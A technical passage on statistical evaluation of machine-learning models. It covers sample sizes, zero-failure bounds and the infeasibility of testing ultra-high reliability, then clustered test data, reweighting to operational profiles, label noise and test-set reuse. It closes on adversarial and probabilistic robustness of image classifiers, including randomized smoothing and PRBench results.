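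The simulation probably understates the problem for safety testing. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies evenly from between 0 and 1, so many of their simulated models had middling accuracy, where the normal approximation works well. They also disagree with Miller less than their title suggests, since they accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But the Wilson interval takes one line of code and does no worse on large tests, so there seems little reason to use a cruder method for a single score.

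A comparison between two models needs more care. If both answer the same questions, Miller advises calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Hard questions tend to lower both scores together, and this shared variation cancels out. To detect a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of tests, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equally good models, the number of questions has to be about

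$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. Language models can also vary between repeated runs on one question, which adds to this variance.

To detect a difference of 3 percentage points, Miller sets $\omega^2$ at 1/9, obtains 969 questions and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The value 1/9 is a mistake. The example assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives a variance of 1/12 and about 727 questions. The advice still works as a rough guide. When answers are either right or wrong, $\omega^2$ is close to the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. Detecting the same 3-point difference takes about 860 questions if that share is 10%, and about 2,600 if it is 30%.

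### When no test fails

Suppose all $n$ tests succeed. A model with failure rate $\lambda$ would pass them all with probability $(1-\lambda)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-\lambda)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds because $\ln(1-\lambda)$ is very close to $-\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is small. Testing 200 images with no misses therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 1.5%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

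If one test may fail, the probability of zero or one failure has to drop to 5%, which happens when $n\lambda$ is about 4.74. The same claim then takes about 47,400 tests, or about 63,000 if two may fail.

The testers have to choose between these plans beforehand. Suppose they intend to run 30,000 tests, see one failure, and extend the test to 47,400. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 passes the short test 5% of the time and the extended one another 2.6% of the time, so the risk of accepting it is 7.6% instead of the stated 5%.

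A model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A model with half the permitted failure rate, 1 in 20,000, would complete 30,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. One with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass 74% of the time. The longer plan, which adds 17,400 tests and allows one failure, would raise that to 92%, so its main benefit is that fewer good models fail by chance.

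Engineers also cannot repair the fault and resume counting, because retraining produces a new function, which may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that repairing a conventional program can likewise introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence that it did not.

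### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Some safety requirements are far stricter than 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

By the zero-failure bound, showing a rate below one in a billion hours with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Suppose a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, and the observer initially considers all values of $\lambda$ equally plausible. The updated probability density of $\lambda$ is $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the probability that the system survives another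 $t$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify a 50% probability of no failure in the next thousand. Justifying the same probability for the next billion hours would first require a billion hours without failure.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) calculates how long testers would wait to see a single failure. The example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. A single copy would run for an expected 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an expected 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

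One way engineers have tried to get around this problem is to find and remove faults during testing and extrapolate the improvement. But the most common faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

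Using redundant programs does not avoid the need for an infeasible amount of testing. If three separately written versions each fail on one input in a million, and a majority vote decides the output, the system would fail on about three inputs in a trillion, provided the versions fail independently. But Butler and Finelli show that the voted system can be ultra-reliable only if every pair of versions almost never fails together. To check the independence assumption, testers would have to measure those joint failures directly, which would take just as much testing.

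Evidence from outside the test can help to a limited extent. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding again at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 11 in 12 after ten successes. They also consider an observer who wants to conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. That observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins. A justified prior belief is therefore very valuable, and conservative Bayesian inference is one attempt to use such beliefs cautiously.

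Littlewood and Strigini's argument is about what anyone can establish before release, so it doesn't rule out ultra-reliable products. They mention telephone switches for which records from the many units in service reportedly showed that they met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very hard.

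The argument matters for learned models when the model alone must meet a large share of a strict safety target. Testing can support a moderate requirement. For the aircraft alert's limit of 2 failures in 10,000 operations, it would take about 15,000 failure-free approaches. But the unit of measurement can hide how strict a requirement is. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) assume that a car in a city meets one obstacle a minute. A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 then fails 0.06 times an hour. Under the same assumption, a limit of one failure in a billion hours would mean one miss in 60 billion obstacles, and testers would need about 180 billion obstacles without a miss to support it.

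### How the method changes the sample size

The number of test cases also depends on which guarantee the testers want. Pai wants the measured miss rate of the runway-sign detector to be within $\epsilon = 0.012$ of the true rate with a probability of at least $1 - \delta = 0.999$. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is half the gap between the required miss rate, 0.1, and the highest acceptable one, 0.124.

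Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for the average of any independent values between 0 and 1:

$$P(|\hat\lambda-\lambda|>\epsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

With these values, $n$ must be at least 26,393 images. Pai calls this a pessimistic worst case and mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. That approximation gives $n = z^2\lambda(1-\lambda)/\epsilon^2$, where $z$ is 3.29 for a two-sided risk of 0.001. If the miss rate $\lambda$ is 10%, $n$ is about 6,800 images.

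The two figures differ mostly because the methods make different assumptions about the rate. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.09 at a miss rate of 10% and at most 0.25 at any rate. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the largest variance. If the normal approximation did too, it would require about 18,800 images, so knowing roughly how often the detector fails reduces the number needed by about 12,000.

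The normal approximation's figure of 6,800 images relies on an extra assumption, that the miss rate is about 10%. If the rate were really 12.4%, the test would need about 8,200 images to reach the promised precision. The method is also only approximate, although with about 680 expected misses, the problems that affect small tests hardly arise. Hoeffding's guarantee holds for every sample size and every failure rate. Both methods require independent images from the operational profile and a model that was fixed before the test. With either method, halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample.

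For rare failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires far more tests than necessary. Suppose testers see no failures and want to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A one-sided Hoeffding bound requires about 150 million tests, while the exact calculation requires about 30,000. The difference arises because the bound must hold for variances as high as 0.25, and the variance of a result at that failure rate is only about 0.0001.

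### Dependent test cases

The estimates so far treat test cases as independent. But misses tend to persist from one video frame to the next, as with the runway sign, so 1,000 frames from 100 clips contain much less information about the failure rate than 1,000 separate scenes.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the correlation between two results from the same group. If $n$ results come in groups of $m$, the variance of their average is

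$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda)=\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For 100 clips of 10 frames with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 182. Adding new clips increases the effective sample size much more than lengthening existing ones. If the same 100 clips had 100 frames each, the test would have 10,000 frames but an effective sample size of about 198, and adding more frames to each clip could not raise it above 200.

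A test without failures cannot be used to estimate $\rho$, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count clips rather than frames. If none of 100 independent clips contains a miss, the share of clips with any miss is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If the clips are equally long, the miss rate per frame cannot exceed that share. Treating all 1,000 frames as independent would give a bound of 0.3%.

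Benchmark questions form groups too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error of a model's score, which reduces the effective number of questions to about 1,000. For RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%. The correlation between results on questions about the same passage therefore has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from the number of questions per passage.

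Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the design effect predicts the spread of real scores. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. A small language model attempted the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 from the results. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Intervals calculated without accounting for the templates were about equally wide in both cases, so their coverage dropped from 99% to 51%.

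The textbook formula predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77. The measured factor was 3.52 on templates that Qiu had kept out of the estimate. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the comparison sets used a large part of a limited pool, which made their scores vary less. After Qiu corrected for this, the prediction rose to 3.49.

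Sampling from only a few groups loses less precision when the members of each group are more varied. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only about 0.03. A sample of 40 tasks from two projects estimated the failure rate about as precisely as 26 tasks chosen at random.

With so few groups, the test data cannot show how much groups differ. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard errors adjusted for groups still gave poor coverage in small simulated tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the grouping worked at every size. Qiu found that 95% intervals made by resampling whole projects had 53% coverage when the tasks came from two projects and 0% when they came from one. Qiu then estimated the correlation from the published results of earlier systems and widened the new system's interval accordingly,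 which restored coverage to 94–95% on SWE-bench. This method assumes that the correlation is similar for the new system and the earlier ones, but it varied considerably from system to system.

### A sample from the wrong conditions

A large, independent sample can still come from the wrong population. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of daytime images and 6% of night images, and 10% of the test images were taken at night. The expected failure rate on the test is $0.9\times1\% + 0.1\times6\%$, or 1.5%. If 40% of the images in use are night images, the failure rate in use is $0.6\times1\% + 0.4\times6\%$, or 3%. Adding test images in the original proportions only narrows the confidence interval around 1.5%.

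If the testers know the operational profile, they can correct the result by reweighting. They divide the conditions into strata, here day and night, measure the failure rate $\hat\lambda_s$ in each, and combine the rates using each stratum's share $q_s$ of the profile:

$$\hat\lambda = \sum_s q_s\,\hat\lambda_s, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda)=\sum_s q_s^2\,\frac{\lambda_s(1-\lambda_s)}{n_s}.$$

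Each night image now counts four times as much as it did in the raw average, and each day image two thirds as much. This weighting removes the bias but increases the variance, because the estimate depends mostly on the few night images. The table compares five ways of using 1,000 images.

| Test of 1,000 images | Expected result | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 900 day and 100 night, raw | 1.5% | 0.38 |
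| 900 day and 100 night, reweighted | 3.0% | 0.97 |
| Random sample of use | 3.0% | 0.54 |
| Stratified, 600 day and 400 night | 3.0% | 0.53 |
| Stratified, 386 day and 614 night | 3.0% | 0.49 |

The raw test has the smallest standard error but gives the wrong failure rate. After reweighting, the same images are about as informative as 310 drawn at random from use. Stratified sampling, which fixes the number of images from each condition before collection starts, would have been better. The last row shows the most efficient split, which has a larger share of night images than occurs in use because results vary more at night. The estimate then weights both rates by the operational profile.

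The same idea extends from strata to single inputs. Testers can draw each input $x_i$ from some other distribution $g$ that favours likely failures, and correct for this by weighting:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

If $g$ yields failures more often and the testers know both probabilities, the estimate can be more precise for the same labelling effort. Dong and colleagues know of only two earlier methods that explicitly use the operational profile to test learned components, and both save effort by using information about the inputs or the model to choose cases. One uses stratified sampling. The other uses signs that the model may misclassify an input, while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased. They distinguish this from testing that aims only to find as many failures as possible. Such testing is useful for repairs, but the share of failures it finds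 is not the failure rate in use.

In Qiu's experiment, choosing software projects with equal probability, regardless of size, gave an average score 3 to 4 percentage points below the full benchmark's. Reweighting the results by task difficulty removed most of this bias. It also reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points, from 7.1 for 40 random tasks, because the mix of easy and hard tasks no longer varied by chance. Reweighting can therefore improve precision when every stratum has enough cases and the weights stay moderate.

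Both techniques depend on knowing the profile. If the testers know only that the night share in use is between 30% and 50%, they can only place the failure rate between 2.5% and 3.5%, however many images they collect. The test images within each stratum also have to resemble those in use. Night images from lit motorways will give the wrong rate for unlit lanes, and changing the weight given to the night stratum will not correct it.

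Neither reweighting nor stratified analysis can estimate the failure rate in conditions missing from the test set. Suppose 2% of the images the detector receives in use show snow and the test set has none. Reweighting has no snow results to adjust, and in the second formula a region that the testers never sample adds nothing to the sum. If the failure rate elsewhere is 3%, the overall rate lies between 2.94% and 4.94%, depending on whether the detector always succeeds or always fails in snow. Narrowing that range requires either images of snow or a rule that keeps the car off the road when it snows. Delseny and colleagues therefore warn that probabilities measured on a dataset cannot serve as safety indicators as they stand.

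### Wrong labels and reused tests

Labelling errors add a doubt that no interval in this section includes. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observe that most research has concentrated on quantifying uncertainty and has paid little attention to how the quality of the data contributes to it. For two classes, and labelling errors that occur at a known rate $e$ independently of the model's errors, testers can work back from the measured failure rate to the true one:

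$$\lambda=\frac{\lambda_{\text{measured}}-e}{1-2e}.$$

In the earlier example, this correction turns the measured 2.96% back into 1%, but the result is sensitive to $e$. If the testers know only that between 1.5% and 2.5% of labels are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.5%, even with an unlimited test set.

When a model must have a very low failure rate, testers have to recheck the labels. In 30,000 tests with 2% wrong labels, a nearly perfect model would appear to fail about 600 times. Experts can recheck those 600 cases and remove the false alarms. This still misses failures where the model's output matches a wrong label. If model errors and label errors are independent, at most about 2% of the model's failures are missed, but the share could be much larger if they are not. Testers should therefore also recheck a random sample of the apparent successes.

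Reusing one test set causes a different bias. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 3%, and test them all on the same 1,000 images. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the lowest measured rate will be about 2% by luck alone. Real versions share many mistakes, which reduces the effect. Trying many models also makes it more likely that one will reach a pass mark by luck. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing all 30,000 tests, but if developers try 20 such models with unrelated failures, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

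Testers can allow for this if they know the number of attempts. If they divide the permitted 5% risk equally among 20 models, each model must pass $\ln(20/0.05)/0.0001$ tests, or about 60,000. Doubling the test set is therefore enough for 20 attempts, whether or not the models' failures are related. The correction remains valid when developers design each version after the last one failed, provided that they learn nothing from the test images except that it failed.

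Developers who see which images failed and retrain on them lose this protection, because the new model can pass every image in the test set and do no better on other images. A guarantee would have to cover every function that training could have produced from those images. Delseny and colleagues calculate that one classical bound of this type needs about $10^{15}$ examples for a network of moderate complexity and a tolerance of 1 in 100,000. They describe the approach as correct in theory but intractable in practice, though researchers have proved tighter bounds in some cases. Testing the retrained model on fresh images requires far fewer examples.

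## Measuring robustness to small changes in the input

Testing a classifier on randomly drawn images can show that it rarely fails on the kind of photographs it will be used on, but can miss failures on slightly altered versions of those photographs. For example, it may label a picture of a dog correctly, then label it "cat" after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

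A model is locally robust at an input $x$, within a distance $r$, if it gives the same answer for every input within that distance:

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le r.$$

The robust radius at $x$ is the largest distance for which this holds. Its value depends on the measure of distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the $L_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An $L_2$ distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). An $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, a common limit in attack research, lets every value change by up to 8 levels. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072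 values, this allows an $L_2$ distance of up to 1.74.

A robust answer can still be wrong, so testers usually measure robustness only on images that the model labels correctly, or give wrongly labelled images a radius of zero.

### Attacks and proofs

An attack is a program that searches for a change to the input, within a permitted distance, that alters the model's answer. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the model's loss. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original if necessary, and repeats this ten or twenty times.

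A successful attack at distance 0.02 proves that the robust radius is below 0.02, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the radius is larger, because a better search might have succeeded. Attack results therefore give only an upper bound on the robust radius, and this bound can be far above the true value. In *PRBench*, a benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), one model still labelled 33% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, but none under a different attack with the same number of steps. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke most of the defences that researchers had proposed based on such tests.

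Formal verification means trying to prove that no successful attack exists. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If we fix which units are active, meaning that their input is positive, the network is a linear function, and a solver can check whether any permitted change alters the answer. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, so the running time probably cannot stay manageable for every large network. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

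Conservative verifiers are faster. They calculate a range that each layer's outputs must stay within, and certify the image if the correct class still scores highest under the worst combination of values in those ranges. If the ranges are too wide, the verifier cannot certify the image even when the model is robust. The distance it can certify is therefore a lower bound on the robust radius.

*Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (2021) defines the robustness of a whole network as the smallest robust radius over a dataset. A single image close to a decision boundary can therefore give the network a low score, so studies more often report the share of images whose classification stays the same under changes up to a fixed size.

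### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing makes certification possible for large networks by replacing the original classifier with a smoothed one. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies with random Gaussian noise added, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover a company that deploys the original network.

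Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value, and the network gives the top class to a noisy copy with probability at least $p$. An attacker who shifts the image by $\delta$ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the top class's probability can fall. Cohen and colleagues show that it falls furthest for a network whose decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. In that worst case, the probability after the shift is

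$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The top class still wins as long as this exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. After a shift of 0.5, the top class's probability would still be at least 0.61, and it could fall to one half only if the shift reached 0.64. An attacker limited to a shift of 0.64 could change 100 pixel values by about 16 levels each. In an image with 3,072 values, the noise has a typical $L_2$ length of about 28, which is far larger than any change the certificate covers.

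The exact value of $p$ can't be calculated for a neural network, so the program estimates it. It selects a likely top class from a small batch of noisy copies, counts how often that class appears in a fresh batch of $n$ copies, and calculates a one-sided lower confidence limit for $p$. If this limit is not above one half, the program abstains. Cohen and colleagues use 100,000 copies and accept a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023). At the same risk, about 930 matching labels out of 1,000 would give the example's lower limit of 0.9.

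The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$, however robust the classifier is.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on $p$ | Largest certified radius for $\sigma=0.5$ |
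|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the practical limit on the certified radius at around $4\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) puts the number of noisy copies of the input needed to reach that limit with 99.9% confidence at about 100,000. In fact, 100,000 copies reach only $3.8\sigma$, and $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000.

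Stronger noise proportionally increases the largest radius that can be certified, but it also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 3, their best choice was $\sigma=1$, which reduced accuracy to 44%. Only 12% of images were both labelled correctly and certified to a radius of at least 3.

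Certification also takes a lot of computing time, since certifying 10,000 images with 100,000 copies each requires a billion runs of the network. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) presents a method intended to reduce this number by a factor of a hundred. Under the formula above, using fewer copies lowers the largest radius that can be certified, so such a reduction requires either a different way of estimating the radius or accepting smaller certified radii.

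### What share of small changes causes a failure

Attacks, proofs and certificates all concern the worst change within some distance. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) argued that this is often the wrong thing to measure, and proposed measuring the probability of failure under random perturbation instead, an approach now known as probabilistic robustness. For example, a classifier for objects in a car's path will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, and a manufacturer who learns that one exists still does not know whether they are common.

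The tester chooses a distribution of perturbations around an image, for example all changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value with equal probability. Let $s(x')$ be the highest score the model gives to any wrong class for the perturbed image $x'$, minus its score for the right class. The model fails when $s(x')$ is zero or more, so the failure share is

$$q=P\bigl(s(x')\ge 0\bigr).$$

Some papers report $1-q$, the share of perturbations that leave the answer correct. Randomized smoothing also uses random perturbations, but to certify a worst-case distance. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, therefore groups it with the worst-case methods.

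The simplest way to estimate $q$ is to draw $N$ perturbations and count the failures. The standard error, as a fraction of $q$, is about $1/\sqrt{Nq}$. Estimating a failure share of 3 in 10 million to within about a quarter of its value therefore takes about 60 million perturbations of a single image.

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951, reaches rare failures in stages. The version that Webb and colleagues adapted works as follows:

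1. Draw, say, 1,000 random perturbations and calculate the score $s$ for each.
2. Set a level that the highest-scoring tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
5. Set a new, higher level from the new scores and repeat until the level reaches zero, where failures begin.

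The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each level. If six levels each keep a tenth and 30% of the last set are failures, the failure share is $0.1^6\times0.3$, or 3 in 10 million. With 100 random steps per copy, this takes about 600,000 runs of the model instead of 60 million. The relative error would be about 24% if the steps made the copies independent, and larger otherwise.

When a model has no failures in the region, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a failure share of zero. This result is statistical evidence rather than proof, because the copies move towards higher scores and could miss a small, isolated pocket of failures surrounded by low scores. Any failure they find is real, and engineers can inspect it.

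Such estimates are hard to check because plain sampling can confirm them only when failures are fairly common. *SCARCE* (2026), which introduces a newer estimator, uses a million random perturbations per image as its ground truth on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A sample of that size will contain about ten failures if 1 in 100,000 perturbations causes a failure, but usually none if only 1 in 10 million does. Zhao lists 15 papers on estimating probabilistic robustness and related measures, and calls the lack of a standard benchmark for the estimators an open problem.

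Dong and colleagues applied an attack, a verifier and multilevel splitting to the same two images, a digit from MNIST and a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each image, they compared a standard model with one trained adversarially, on images altered by an attack.

| Image and training | Permitted change | Smallest successful change found | Verifier | Estimated failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
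| Digit, standard | 0.3 | 0.315 | No proof | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Digit, adversarial | 0.3 | 0.791 | No proof | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Photograph, standard | 0.1 | 0.019 | No proof | 0.42 |
| Photograph, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.215 | No proof | 2 × 10⁻²² |

In three of the four rows, the attack found no failures within the permitted distance, and the verifier could not prove that there were none. The failure share is more informative in those cases, but the exact powers of ten mean little, because real noise never matches the tester's chosen distribution closely enough for a probability of 10⁻¹⁹ to be taken literally. These three results are best read as "practically no failures under this kind of noise".

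### Why random noise can miss what an attack finds

A flat decision boundary shows how much the two kinds of measurement can differ. Suppose an image with 3,072 values lies at an $L_2$ distance of 0.1 from the boundary between "dog" and "cat", and the permitted distance is 1. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary needs only a tenth of the permitted distance, so the model fails the worst-case test.

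Now suppose that random noise moves the image by the full distance of 1, in a random direction. The image crosses the boundary only if it moves more than 0.1 towards it. The movement is spread over all 3,072 dimensions, so the part along any one direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. The chance that the part towards the boundary exceeds 0.1 is about 1 in 70 million, so a tester who tried a million random perturbations would have a 1.4% chance of seeing at least one failure.

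Which result matters depends on what causes the perturbations. If an attacker can calculate or search for the right direction, the distance of 0.1 matters and the failure share of 1 in 70 million is irrelevant. For electronic noise in a camera, which is not aimed in any direction, the failure share is the better measure, and rejecting the model because of one bad direction would be excessive. Zhao makes the same distinction, linking worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to safety and reliability.

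The share of failures still depends on the noise distribution the tester picks. In *PRBench*, a standard model kept its correct answer under 47% of strong perturbations when the noise was uniform, but under about 30% when it was Gaussian or Laplace noise of the same nominal strength. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for cases where the distribution is unknown. If the tester has the actual camera, measuring its noise seems preferable. Fog and motion blur change an image far more than these small distances allow.

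### PRBench

Zhang and colleagues compared training methods on worst-case and probabilistic robustness. They trained 229 models across 7 image datasets, 10 architectures and 13 training methods. To measure worst-case robustness, they ran four attacks and recorded the accuracy that remained. To measure probabilistic robustness, they applied 100 random perturbations to each test image that the model had labelled correctly.

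*PRBench*'s detailed example is ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10, and the table gives its results for five training methods. The attack column uses AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, and the noise columns use uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value. The last two columns, which are not in *PRBench*, multiply accuracy on unaltered images by the share of perturbations that leave a correct answer intact. This approximates the share of all noisy images the model gets right.

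| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Answer kept, noise 0.03 | Answer kept, noise 0.12 | Right overall, noise 0.03 | Right overall, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | about 0% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
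| Adversarial, aimed at random noise | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

The standard model is a real case of the pattern in the flat-boundary example. It kept 97.6% of its correct answers under weak random noise and none under attack. Larger networks had the same problem. A vision transformer with 307 million parameters got 98.5% of unaltered images right and kept 99.3% of those correct answers under weak noise, but it also got none right under AutoAttack.

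Adversarially trained models did better on both measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to random noise generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The comparison favours adversarial training partly because it leaves out images that a model gets wrong before any noise is added. The PGD-trained model's accuracy on unaltered images was 11 percentage points lower than the standard model's. If those mistakes are counted, the standard model is right more often than the PGD-trained model under weak noise, and training with Gaussian noise does at least as well as PGD training at both strengths. For a system that faces sensor noise but no attackers, training with noise therefore looks like the better choice here. It is also faster. Training with uniform noise took 3 seconds per pass through the data,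 against 30 for PGD training.

The benchmark also reports the share of images for which the model's answer stays correct under at least 99% of perturbations. This share was 89.8% for the standard model and 98.0% for the PGD-trained one. These figures are less precise than they look because each image is tested with only 100 perturbations. An image with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass about 40% of the time, with at most one failure. The averages in the table are much more precise because they combine nearly a million perturbations.

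Robustness has to be measured on images the model was not trained on. Under a PGD attack, the PGD-trained model's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on its training images than on the test images. Under weak random noise, the gap was 11 points.

### From local failure shares to a failure rate

A failure share describes the surroundings of one image, while a safety engineer usually needs the failure rate over everything the model meets in use. The sum over small regions that Dong and colleagues use connects the two. They calculate it with what they call a reliability assessment model, which has four steps:

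1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same true label.
2. Estimate the probability $p_i$ that the next input in use falls in cell $i$.
3. Estimate the failure share $q_i$ within each cell from random inputs in it.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products.

The second step uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every collected input and adds the bumps together. The method needs no labels, so engineers can use large amounts of raw operational data.

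Three cells are enough to show how the sum behaves.

| Cell | Probability in use | Failure share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.0132** |

The failure rate is 1.32%. Only one input in twenty falls in cell C, but that cell accounts for three quarters of the failures. A plain average of the three cells' failure shares would be 7%, because it gives all three cells equal weight.

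The result is also sensitive to the estimated probabilities. With 1,000 random inputs per cell, sampling error in the failure shares gives the total a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points. If the engineers have assigned 0.02 too much probability to cell A and 0.02 too little to cell C, the total is wrong by 0.4 percentage points. Dong and colleagues include both kinds of error in an upper confidence bound, treating all the estimates as independent. The probability estimates cannot be strictly independent, because they must add up to 1 and an error in one forces an error in another.

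### Labels for cells without data

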